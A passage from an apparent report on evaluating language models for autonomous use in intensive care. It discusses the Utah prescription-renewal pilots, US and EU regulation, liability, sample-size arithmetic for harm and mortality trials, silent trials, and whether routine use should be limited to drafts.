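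The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They also agreed with 69% of its decisions not to renew and thought the rest were overly cautious. Out of 1,000 requests, that would be about 655 renewals the physicians agreed with, 65 they questioned, and 87 patients they thought were sent to a physician unnecessarily.

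A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and agreement rose to 97% when either physician's approval was enough. This method can only raise agreement, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had accepted. The reviewers also worked for the company and relied on information the AI had gathered. This was sign-off review, with the weaknesses described earlier, so their agreement is an imperfect measure of safety.

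Utah's contract with Doctronic sets no minimum for how often physicians must agree with the software, but its later contract with another company, Legion Health, does. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion Health's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Neither of Doctronic's figures would meet the 98% requirement, though the two pilots may count agreement differently.

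The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's early status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found potential vulnerabilities. Because a physician had to approve every prescription renewal, these results provide no direct evidence about autonomous use.

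Utah has nevertheless approved bolder pilots. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes one in which Nolla Health's AI has been allowed since 5 October 2026 to start treatment with any of eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. The smaller number is easier to defend because the drugs carry little risk.

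### Why these tasks are easier to bound

| | Automated ventilation | Eye screening | Utah renewals | Open-ended ICU advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Mainly exhaled carbon dioxide and oxygen saturation | Photographs of the retina | Pill bottle, prescription history, patient's answers | Whatever the record contains |
| Possible outputs | A change in ventilator settings | Refer, screen again later, or no result | Renew or pass to a physician | Almost any drug, test or procedure |
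| Standard for judging it | Preset ranges | A reading centre's grade | A physician's agreement | Often disputed, or known only later |
| Fallback | Previous level of support | An eye specialist | A physician | A doctor who may be busy elsewhere |

When software has few possible outputs, a developer can test each one on many patients. IDx-DR had to separate two groups, and its trial had 198 people in the smaller one. A model that can recommend any ICU treatment will give some kinds of advice so rarely that even a large trial will contain few examples. The inputs also vary, and some of their flaws are hard to detect. A blurred photograph is easy to detect and reject, but a record that lacks the nurse's remark about mottled skin looks complete.

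Parts of intensive care could be made just as narrow. A controller might raise or lower norepinephrine to keep the man's mean pressure near 65, stop at a maximum dose, and call a nurse if the signal from his arterial catheter failed. But measuring one number and adjusting one pump hardly requires a language model. A language model's advantage is its breadth, which also makes its task hard to bound.

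The software also needs to stay fixed after testing, because the results apply only to the version tested. The FDA's classification rule for retinal diagnostic software requires a protocol that describes which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under Doctronic's proposal, by contrast, clinical outcomes would feed back into training so that the system continuously improves. One of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might correct the system's excessive caution, but it could also let through renewals that the tested version would have stopped. The agreement doesn't require the company to repeat the first phase after such a change, though the state can impose further safeguards. A hospital that uses a language model through an outside supplier has the same problem if the supplier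 can replace the model without telling the hospital.

### When US law treats decision support as a medical device

Since 2016, section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has excluded some clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device. The software has to meet all four conditions:

- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system.
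- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, because the developer must not intend her to rely primarily on them for decisions about a patient.

Software that fails the test is a device, which is not illegal but must meet FDA requirements that depend on its risk. Software that analyses the waveform from the man's arterial catheter fails the first condition, and software that changes the pump rate on its own does more than recommend something to a professional.

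Advice to add vasopressin, based on charted notes and laboratory values, is a harder case. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies the conditions. Software that advises on a time-critical decision fails the fourth condition, because the FDA does not expect the clinician to have enough time to review the basis for the advice. Much advice about vasopressors would probably fail for this reason, even though a doctor enters the order. A suggestion to restart blood pressure tablets at discharge is more likely to pass.

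The revision also relaxed a rule in the 2022 guidance, which favoured software that offered several options over software that gave one specific answer. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Guidance describes how the agency plans to use its powers and doesn't change the statute.

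The basis of a language model's advice is difficult to show in full. Software can show a doctor the patient's data, the guideline passage and the model's known limits, but not the statistical associations that produced the advice. Displaying a basis also doesn't ensure that anyone reviews it properly, as the experiment with CORA's citations showed. The legal test concerns whether a clinician can review the advice, which is much easier to establish than how well she reviews it under pressure.

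The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah could waive only state rules, and the agreement leaves federal law in force. The FDA authorised IDx-DR after a trial, but it has so far chosen not to act on Doctronic, and that choice isn't evidence of whether the system works.

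### What EU law requires of human oversight

In the European Union, a medical AI system can fall under both the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, and the AI Act. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, and in class III, the highest, if its decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent body normally has to assess the device before sale. A medical device that uses AI and needs such an assessment also counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

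Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The article doesn't generally require a clinician to approve each output, so it doesn't by itself prohibit autonomous use. Having a nurse watch an automated ventilator, with the ability to switch it off, might satisfy it. A two-minute window to veto a norepinephrine change probably would not, because the law requires effective oversight.

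These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices into a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply to them directly.

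### Who answers for an error

Under sign-off review, it is well established that a doctor who signs an order or a summary is responsible for it. If it injures the patient, a court asks whether she acted with reasonable care, and the fact that software wrote the text is not in itself a defence. Her hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it can also be liable for its own failures, such as introducing a drafting tool without training anyone to use it. Mandatory completion would make her responsibility for the blank fields even clearer, because she would make the decisions in them.

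The developer's liability is less settled. US courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product, which affects whether a patient can sue over a defect without proving carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, and it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

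Autonomous use removes the person whose conduct courts usually examine. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not worked out how to assign responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Companies have filled part of the gap by contract. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR assumes liability in place of clinicians, and describes this arrangement as exceptional. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

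The Utah agreement handles several kinds of liability separately. An injured patient keeps every legal remedy against Doctronic. The company must cover claims against the two state offices involved. The state licensing division can't discipline the physician named on a renewal if she only lent her name and had no contact with the patient, but this doesn't stop the patient from suing her. A clinician's name on a prescription therefore no longer proves that the clinician made the decision. HealthDay reports that Nolla's prescriptions also carry a clinician's name although no person writes them.

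Legal scholars have proposed rules for such cases, but these are not current law. Sullivan and Schweikart (2019), in *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?*, discuss treating an AI system as a legal person that carries its own insurance. They also discuss common enterprise liability, under which everyone involved in making and using the system would share the cost of an injury, and the patient would not have to prove whose mistake caused it. That would help a patient injured by a pump setting that a model recommended from an outdated note. But it would make a hospital pay for faults in software it could not inspect, unless its contract let it recover the money from the developer.

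## What evidence would justify autonomous use in intensive care

A claim that a language model can safely act alone in intensive care is testable only if it specifies one version of the model, one task, one group of patients, a list of permitted actions, and a rule for handing over to a clinician. Without these limits, the claim covers too many drugs, patients and situations to test.

Suppose the man with septic shock is recovering by his second afternoon. He is on 12 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute, and someone has to lower the dose in small steps and watch how he responds. A hospital that wanted a language model to do this could set these limits, all of which are invented:

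- Version: one model with a fixed prompt and fixed settings
- Task: lowering norepinephrine while mean arterial pressure stays at 65 mm Hg or above
- Patients: adults with septic shock and an arterial catheter, whose mean pressure has been at least 70 for an hour
- Permitted action: a reduction of 0.5 micrograms a minute, at most once every half hour, down to a dose of 2
- Handover: a nurse takes over if the pressure falls below 65, the catheter signal fails, the data conflict, or the model is too unsure

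Lowering the dose from 12 to 2 takes 20 reductions over about ten hours. The task suits a first test because waiting is fairly safe. If the system gives the nurse five minutes to object to a reduction, the man spends those minutes on a dose that is already working. The nurse can also restore the previous dose quickly.

A controller that reads only the blood pressure could do most of this work, so the language model is useful only if it uses the rest of the record, such as a note that the man is about to start dialysis or has passed black stools, which suggest bleeding. The tests therefore have to compare the model with a simple controller as well as with the staff.

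### Seven stages

No single guideline covers all the evidence a language model would need for autonomous use in intensive care. In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) propose five phases for evaluating software that predicts risks: tests on stored records, a feasibility study, a pilot at one hospital, a randomised trial at several hospitals, and monitoring after release. They consider this framework necessary but insufficient for language models, partly because these models can give different answers to the same question. The table adapts the five phases to a system that acts on patients.

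| Stage | Question | Measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from other hospitals | Does the model work on unfamiliar patients and charting habits? | Error in predicting the pressure after each recorded reduction | It predicts worse than the simple controller at any hospital |
| Stress tests | Does it hand over when data are missing or contradictory? | Reductions it proposes when it should hand over | It proposes any reduction without a catheter signal |
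| Silent trial | Does it cope with live data? | Late or missing data, and proposals made shortly before staff raised the dose | Its results are worse than on stored records by more than a preset amount |
| Recommendations with approval | Do staff use its advice well? | Sound advice accepted, and planted errors caught in simulations | Staff miss more planted errors than a preset limit |
| Action with a veto | How often does a reduction cause serious harm? | Serious harms per reduction, and all vetoes | One serious harm occurs, until an independent panel has reviewed it |
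| Randomised trial | Do patients do no worse than with usual care, within a set margin? | Deaths, blood pressure and hours on norepinephrine | An independent committee finds clear evidence of harm at a planned check |
| Monitored release | Does the system stay safe? | Serious harms per 1,000 reductions, by version and patient group | Harms exceed a preset limit, or anyone changes the system without retesting it |

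The hospital has to set each limit before it sees the results. If a system fails and its developers adjust it, they have to test it on new cases, since they could otherwise tune it until it passed the old ones.

### Why agreement with past doctors is weak evidence

The model's rate of agreement with staff is the easiest thing to measure on stored records, but a high score may mean little, as with the Turkish discharge decisions. If staff left the norepinephrine dose unchanged in 90% of half-hour periods, a program that never changed it would agree with them 90% of the time and keep every patient on the drug indefinitely.

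Patients' outcomes alone are not enough to justify autonomous use. Staff usually lower the dose for patients who are already recovering, so good results after those reductions are weak evidence of what would happen if a model lowered the dose for other patients.

*AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends causal off-policy evaluation, which uses past decisions to estimate how patients would have done under the model's decisions. One common method gives more weight to patients whom staff happened to treat as the model would have. This works only if the record contains the reasons for the staff's choices. If a nurse kept a patient's drug dose up because she saw mottled skin on his knees but didn't chart it, the method can't adjust for the mottling.

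Long sequences of decisions make it even harder to evaluate a model from stored patient records. If staff made the same choice as the model 80% of the time at each of 20 steps, and the steps were independent, only about 1% of patients (0.8²⁰) would have received the model's whole sequence. A dataset of 1,000 patients would then include only about 12 to learn from.

### Taking information away

The stress tests could use a method that Sivanathan and colleagues developed for triage, in which evaluators know the right action but withhold varying amounts of information from the model. For norepinephrine, they could present each case twice, once complete and once without the catheter reading. They could also supply a catheter pressure of 74 alongside a cuff pressure of 58, or add a false note that the patient stopped receiving norepinephrine at noon.

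Models need to be tested separately on false information because they often accept it. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an experiment by Omar and colleagues in which models built on invented clinical details in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the safeguard. In another test of 10,932 questions, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% after researchers added a plausible falsehood. Both tests used written prompts rather than live ICU data, and the results apply only to the models tested.

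The scoring also has to count failures to act. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a test of 4,249 management decisions in which 76.6% of the errors were omissions. The equivalent here would be failing to hand over when the man starts bleeding. Unnecessary handovers also need to count against the system, because one that hands over every patient isn't useful.

If the tests use simulated patients, the simulator needs checking too. Sivanathan and colleagues want evidence that clinicians can't tell its cases from real ones, that rare emergencies occur as often as in reality, and that results in the simulator predict results in real patients. The last matters most for a drug controller, because almost any controller will look safe if simulated patients respond to norepinephrine more predictably than real ones.

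### What a silent trial can and cannot show

In a silent trial, the model runs on live patient data while the treating staff can't see its outputs. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) identifies the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in medical AI. A silent trial can supply some of that evidence.

*The silent trial* (2022) shows that such a trial can reveal failures missed in development. The model it tested, which was not a language model, identified blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After the team corrected these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

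Silent running can also expose a badly chosen test population. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running models inside a hospital record system, warns that developers sometimes exclude patients because of facts that nobody knew at the time of the prediction. For example, they might have tested the norepinephrine model only on patients who eventually came off the drug. In live use, the model would also make predictions for patients who were about to get worse.

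But a silent trial can't show the effect of acting. Suppose the model would lower the man's dose from 12 to 11.5 at two o'clock, but the nurse leaves it at 12. At half past two his pressure is 74, and nobody knows what it would have been on 11.5. The model's next decision also starts from a dose it would not have given, so the trial never tests its sequence of decisions. Nor can the trial show how staff would react to the system. *DEPLOYR* argues more generally that the real test of a model is how using it changes outcomes, however accurate it is on live data.

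*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found that methods for running silent trials vary and that no standard exists. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which covers software that predicts deterioration in hospital patients, reports silent evaluations lasting from half a month to 10 months, with an average of 4.4 months. For the norepinephrine system, it would be better to continue until the trial has included a preset number of difficult cases, because a trial of fixed length might include few patients who suddenly bleed.

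### Which decisions count as evidence

Once the model's advice can reach patients, the hospital can count harms, but not every harmless decision is evidence that the model can act alone. If a nurse approves 950 of 1,000 recommendations and none of the 950 causes harm, any harmful ones may have been among the 50 she rejected. The result then shows only that the model is safe when the nurse reviews its recommendations.

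If a nurse vetoes a dose reduction proposed by the model, leaving that reduction out of the results would give the model credit for the nurse's judgement. An independent panel could review each vetoed reduction without knowing who had objected, and count it as a harm if it would probably have harmed the patient. This rule is cautious because some of those patients might have tolerated the lower dose.

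### How many decisions without harm

Suppose each reduction has a probability p of causing serious harm, and the reductions are independent. The probability of n reductions without any harm is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below p, a hospital needs a run without harm so long that it would occur at most 5% of the time if the rate really were p:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So

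n ≈ 3 ÷ p

By the rule of three, the system needs about 3,000 reductions without a serious harm to show with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Reductions in the same patient aren't independent, though. If the man tolerates one reduction, he will probably tolerate the next, so 20 reductions in one patient provide less information than one reduction in each of 20 patients. A standard correction multiplies the sample by the design effect:

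1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of decisions per patient and ρ is the correlation between decisions in the same patient. With 20 decisions and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The system then needs about 8,700 reductions without harm, from 435 patients.

The hospital would have to check the assumed correlation of 0.1, because at 0.5 the requirement would rise to 1,575 patients. The correction is also only approximate for very rare events.

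A rate below 1 in 1,000 can still be shown after a single harm, but the number of independent reductions needed rises to about 4,750, or roughly 13,800 reductions from 690 patients after the same correction. Even if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one harm in 3,000 independent reductions is about 26%.

A rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high, because over 20 reductions it could mean serious harm to as many as 2% of patients. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would be more reassuring, but establishing it would require 4,350 patients, ten times as many.

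### A trial large enough to compare deaths

The harm count also leaves out damage that nobody connects with a particular reduction. A system that keeps the man's pressure slightly too low for ten hours might injure his kidneys without causing anything staff would report. Only a comparison with similar patients treated without the system can reveal such harm, and random assignment makes the groups similar.

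Suppose 20% of patients die with usual care, and the hospital wants to show that the system adds no more than 2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two groups of n patients is

√(2 × 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ n) = √(0.32 ÷ n)

With a one-sided error of 2.5%, the system passes if the observed difference plus 1.96 standard errors is below 2 points. A system that truly adds 2 points would then pass only 2.5% of the time. For a system that adds no deaths to pass 90% of the time (the trial's power), there must be a further 1.28 standard errors of room. The margin must therefore equal 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors:

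0.02 = 3.24 × √(0.32 ÷ n)

n = 3.24² × 0.32 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 8,400 per arm

The trial needs about 16,800 patients in total. Twenty ICUs, each enrolling 300 patients a year, would take almost three years to enroll them. The ACTiVE trial of automated ventilation had about 600 patients per arm, and the same formula gives a margin of about 7.5 points for a trial of that size.

Even in the larger trial, a system that truly caused one extra death per 100 patients would pass about 36% of the time. Halving the margin to 1 point would require four times as many patients, about 33,600 per arm.

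How staff use the system can also distort the result. If nurses in the automated group switched it off for half their patients, the two groups would receive similar care and have similar death rates. This would count against the system in a trial designed to find a difference, but would help it pass a non-inferiority trial. The team therefore has to report how often the system was in control and separately analyse the patients for whom it stayed on, although they may have been less ill than the others.

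Randomising whole ICUs would avoid making nurses switch between two ways of working, but patients in the same ICU resemble each other, so the design effect again increases the sample size needed. With 400 patients per ICU and a within-ICU correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is about 5, and the trial would need about 42,000 patients per arm.

### Smaller trials with nearer endpoints

A trial can be much smaller if it measures something closer to the task. Suppose the endpoint is the share of time that mean pressure stays between 65 and 75, and this share has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across patients. With a margin of 5 percentage points and the same error and power, the trial needs about 340 patients per arm. If the endpoint is instead whether a patient has any serious fall in pressure, and 10% of patients have one under usual care, a trial with a margin of 4 percentage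 points needs about 1,200 patients per arm.

The catheter records pressure automatically, so staff who know which patients have the system are less able to influence the result. The trial could also finish before the model becomes obsolete.

The smaller trial would not show whether the model improves survival. Automated ventilation and the Kenyan advice tool both improved care by experts' standards without a measurable benefit to patients. A model could also keep blood pressure in range by leaving the norepinephrine dose high for longer than necessary, so the trial has to measure hours on the drug as well. The trial would probably miss rare disasters too. If none occurred among 340 patients, the rule of three would only put the rate below about 1 in 110.

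For a task this narrow, a trial with more immediate endpoints, a separate count of harms in at least 435 patients, and continued tracking of deaths after release might be proportionate. The case for a smaller trial weakens as the model is allowed to do more. If it could also choose drugs or give fluids, blood pressure would no longer reflect most of the ways it could cause harm, and a trial large enough to compare deaths would probably be necessary.

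### Severity and subgroups

A count of harms treats a brief fall in blood pressure the same as a cardiac arrest. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that the score itself should reflect how severe each error is. A hospital might give a brief fall 1 point, a fall that needs emergency treatment 10, and an arrest 1,000. A system that caused 40 brief falls and 2 that needed emergency treatment would score 60, while one that caused 5 brief falls and an arrest would score 1,005, despite causing far fewer harms.

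The weights are value judgements, so clinicians and patients' representatives should agree on them before the trial. Many small improvements can also mask a disaster in the total, so the worst harms need a separate limit that good results elsewhere can't offset.

Reductions can also be safe on average but dangerous for one group of patients. The man took blood pressure tablets before his illness, and patients with long-standing high blood pressure may need a higher pressure than others. If such patients make up a tenth of the 435, they contribute about 870 reductions, equivalent to 300 independent ones. If none of these caused harm, the hospital could conclude only that the group's harm rate is below 1 in 100, a limit ten times higher than the one for all patients. To establish the same limit for this group, the hospital would need 435 patients from it.

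Fosset and colleagues propose pausing the software for a group that shows signs of harm while continuing it for others. They also suggest combining trial data with records from hospitals that treat more patients from an under-represented group, provided the patients and definitions are comparable. Pausing for one group is sensible, but checking many groups produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The protocol should therefore name a few groups in advance and give a medical reason for each.

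### Knowing when to hand over

A doctor who approves each dose can stop a bad decision if she doubts it. Without that approval step, a bad decision is stopped only if the system itself hands it over to a doctor, so autonomous use requires reliable abstention.

Some handovers shouldn't depend on the model. Ordinary software can detect a lost catheter signal and block every reduction until the signal returns. Other situations, such as a note that hints at bleeding, require judgement, and there the system needs a calibrated estimate of the risk that a reduction will cause serious harm. The estimate is calibrated if about 1% of the reductions given a 1% chance of serious harm cause it.

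The hospital can then choose a threshold above which the system hands over. The stress tests should show that it hands over more often as more information is removed. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test by Griot and colleagues in which almost no model recognised that missing information had made a question unanswerable.

Handing decisions over to staff also creates work. A system that checks four eligible patients every half hour makes 192 checks a day, and if it hands over 20% of them, staff receive about 38 requests. The trial should therefore report results for all eligible patients, including those the system handed over, as well as for the decisions it made itself. If the hospital later relaxes the threshold to reduce requests, the system will start acting on harder cases, which the earlier harm count won't cover.

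### When the system fails

Staff also have to cope when the system stops working. Fosset and colleagues describe eye-screening software that matched specialists on stored images but struggled in Thai clinics. Poor lighting and slow internet there disrupted nurses' work and led the software to reject images. In an ICU, the network might fail between two reductions, or the record might still show a pressure from ten minutes ago.

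If the connection fails, the pump should keep its current rate and sound an alarm. A frozen reading is more dangerous because everything appears normal. The hospital can simulate both failures and measure how long nurses take to notice and take over. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, if staff respond in time in all of 59 independent rehearsals, the hospital can be 95% confident that they would do so at least 95% of the time under those conditions.

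Staff who expect a rehearsal will be more alert than they would be at four in the morning after months without a failure. Repeated unannounced rehearsals after release would give a better estimate of how staff respond to a failure, and would show whether nurses who rarely lower norepinephrine themselves can still do it well.

### Retesting after an update

A change to the model, the prompt, the handover threshold or the software that supplies the data may make earlier results unreliable. Changes in medicine can do the same. Fosset and colleagues give the example of sepsis. Experts redefined it in 2016, so models trained on the old definition were predicting a different condition.

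They argue against conventional randomised trials because these can take so long that the model is out of date when the results arrive. They favour adaptive platform trials, in which new versions can be added as arms and old ones dropped. This avoids starting a new trial for each version, but each version still needs enough patients. If three versions share one arm of 8,400 patients, each has about 2,800, too few for the 2-point margin. Pooling the versions assumes that they are equally safe, which the trial is supposed to establish. If a system acts alone, a hospital may have to keep an older version for years because that is the version supported by evidence.

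Some changes don't require restarting the whole programme. Fosset and colleagues recommend specifying in advance which changes are minor, an approach the FDA has formalised in its predetermined change control plans. In their example, a sepsis model becomes less accurate for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital turns off its alerts for that group, engineers recalibrate the model, and the alerts resume after fairness checks and seven days of silent running.

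Seven days may be enough to check that a recalibrated risk score runs properly, but it would be much too short to test a new language model that changes doses. A better first step would be to run the new version on all 8,700 earlier decisions, several times each because a language model's answers can vary. If it differed from the old version in 2% of them, clinicians could examine those 174 cases. If the differences were few and harmless, that might justify returning to the veto stage rather than the beginning. But these runs cover only situations that arose under the old version, so live testing would still be necessary.

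Fosset and colleagues divide monitoring after release into performance monitoring, which checks the model's accuracy and data, and clinical impact monitoring, which follows deaths and other outcomes. A hospital needs both, because an accurate model can stop helping patients if staff begin to ignore it. Neither proves that the system caused a change, so a warning sign may require a new trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire their models.

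### What the current frameworks ask for

*The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to rate the advice that generative AI gives in ICUs. Its 21 items fall into six domains: integration, mastery, precision, applicability, comprehensiveness and timeliness. Fifty-eight panellists from 12 countries and regions reviewed the draft, and 42 voted, including 25 from Taiwan. All 42 considered factual accuracy necessary. Among the items the panel kept, those on timing and reassessment intervals, patient-centred care and suitability for the setting had the least support.

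IMPACT is useful when the model recommends and a doctor decides, because it includes items on urgency, uncertainty and the balance of benefits and harms. It is much less useful for an instruction to a pump, which contains hardly any text to rate. Yeh and colleagues have not yet linked its scores to patients' outcomes, and they expect systems that act as agents to need stricter evaluation.

Reporting guidelines, by contrast, specify what a study should report. DECIDE-AI, whose checklist appears in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, covers early studies in live care, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. The table compares the AI-specific parts of both guidelines with IMPACT.

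| Requirement | IMPACT | DECIDE-AI | CONSORT-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed version, retested after changes | Not covered | Report changes | Report the version and any changes |
| Safe handling of missing or poor data | Not covered | Report how the team handled missing data | Report how the team handled poor or missing data |
| Calibrated abstention | Rates whether a reply admits uncertainty | No specific item | No specific item |
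| Weighting harms by severity | Rates how a reply balances benefits and harms | Report errors and their implications | Report errors and their implications |
| Safety in each subgroup | Rates bias in a reply | Report how the team assessed fairness | No specific item |
| Staff response to failure | Not covered | Report malfunctions, user errors and remedies | Report measures to reduce risks from errors |

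None of the three sets a maximum harm rate or requires a new test after an update. A trial could follow CONSORT-AI fully and still report that its system was dangerous. However, SPIRIT-AI, the matching guideline for trial protocols, recommends that teams specify the system's version, update procedures and human oversight before a trial begins.

Most trials of generative AI in medicine don't yet report even what the guidelines ask for. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) checked 74 reports of 73 medical trials against CONSORT-AI. Only 23.0% fully reported the version of the AI, 36.5% fully reported the analysis of errors, and none of the 72 to which the item applied fully explained how the team handled poor or missing input. The standard was strict, because a report had to answer every question under an item to count as fully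 reporting it. Ko and colleagues also argue that the input items don't suit chatbots, because users write the input during the trial, but that argument wouldn't apply to a system that takes its input from an arterial catheter.

Reporting is also poor in studies closer to intensive care. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (2025) found six clinical evaluations, which reported a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items in DECIDE-AI. None reported whether errors came from the model's advice, malfunctions or users.

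## Whether deployment should be limited to drafting

No language model appears to have passed the tests that would justify letting it act alone in an ICU, so hospitals need an interim rule. One cautious rule would allow a language model in routine care to write only drafts about a patient, and would require an expert to complete specified parts before anyone uses them. It would confine riskier uses, such as recommending a drug or changing a dose, to governed research, meaning a study or pilot with an approved protocol, named people responsible for it, and limits at which it stops. The rule wouldn't cover text that isn't about a patient, such as exam questions for trainees.

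### Three tiers of risk

The closest published proposal comes from Devanand and colleagues, six Australian specialists in intensive care, digital health and related fields. Their framework sorts uses by three criteria: how much harm a wrong output could do, whether staff could reverse the resulting decision, and how much independent clinical judgement staff need to act on the output safely.

| Tier | Uses | Conditions |
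|---|---|---|
| 1, low risk | Drafts of discharge summaries, handover notes and notes of family meetings; teaching material | A clinician reviews the output before using it |
| 2, moderate risk | Guideline summaries, comparisons of drug classes, checklists, case summaries for ward rounds | A clinician checks the output against the record or an authoritative source, and a senior clinician reviews anything that informs a patient's management |
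| 3, high risk | Autonomous advice on diagnosis or treatment, drug doses, ventilator settings, blood pressure control, prognosis, triage, end-of-life decisions | Governed research or controlled pilots only |

The cautious rule is stricter than this framework in two ways. It bars models from advising on patient care in routine use, whereas Tier 2 allows some supervised advice. It also requires an expert to complete the draft, whereas Tier 1 requires only a review. The framework's decision aid includes a question about whether the final text reflects the clinician's own judgement instead of repeating the model's words, but a hurried doctor can simply answer yes.

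The weakest part of the framework is its treatment of documents. Tier 1 assumes that staff can readily detect errors, yet reviewers often miss omissions. The framework is also inconsistent. It treats any output that informs a decision about a patient as at least Tier 2, which should include a handover note, because the day team uses it to decide what to do next. A case summary for the ward round is already in Tier 2, although it may contain the same sentences as the note.

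Devanand and colleagues acknowledge that they based the tiers on their own structured discussions and that nobody has tested the tiers prospectively. Their literature search ended in January 2025, and they call the framework a source of hypotheses, not a guideline ready for practice. The framework therefore shows what a group of careful clinicians considers sensible, but not whether following it reduces harm to patients.

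### The argument for the restriction

The case for limiting routine use to drafts rests on four premises:

- Errors in intensive care can cause fast and irreversible harm.
- The models that researchers have tested make unsafe recommendations.
- Drafts leave time for correction.
- Drafting already brings some benefit.

The evidence for fast and irreversible harm is strong, but only for some decisions. Norepinephrine acts within minutes, and *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* (Réa-Neto and Vieira, 2026) describes ICU decisions as rapid and potentially irreversible. But about 90% of the decisions in the German surgical unit were small. The risk of such harm is therefore a stronger reason to keep models away from fast-acting treatments than from every decision.

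The claim about unsafe recommendations has moderate support. RealICU flagged roughly 9% to 14% of GPT-5.4's recommendations, which is too high for a system that acts alone, but the test did not score physicians for comparison.

Drafts leave time for correction, at least for discharge summaries, but reviewers may not use it. In the simulation with drafted replies to patients, at least 65% of physicians failed to correct each planted error adequately. A handover note also leaves much less time than a discharge summary, since the day team may act on it within minutes.

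The evidence that drafting helps is the weakest of the four. In the small Stanford pilot, physicians reported less burnout, but the time saving was uncertain and the ward was not an ICU. Little is known about whether drafting saves time or prevents errors in an ICU.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't exclude advice that a doctor must approve, because approval also gives her a chance to correct the model. Excluding such advice requires a fifth premise, that doctors follow bad advice too often. Experiments with planted errors support this premise, though most were done outside intensive care. *The “DeepSeek effect” and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of Chinese intensive care physicians, in which 42.2% said they trusted generative AI when it contradicted their own clinical judgement.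 A yes-or-no question can't capture how a doctor weighs a particular case, but if this many doctors would defer to the model, requiring their approval looks like a less secure safeguard.

### Delay, scarce staff and accuracy

Requiring an expert to complete every draft can also harm patients by delaying help. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (Cecconi, Greco and colleagues, 2025), a consensus paper by 22 experts, describes overwhelmed ICUs with staff shortages and increasingly complex cases. A junior doctor alone at night might do better with imperfect advice than with none.

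However, advice can't replace missing staff. In *On the Purpose of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, Drudi, Matta and colleagues describe a hospital where a sepsis alert is accurate, but the antibiotic still arrives late because there are too few nurses and the pharmacy is slow. A shortage also leaves fewer people to notice the model's mistakes. The objection is more convincing where a unit has enough nurses but no specialist, and such units would be good places for the first trials of advice.

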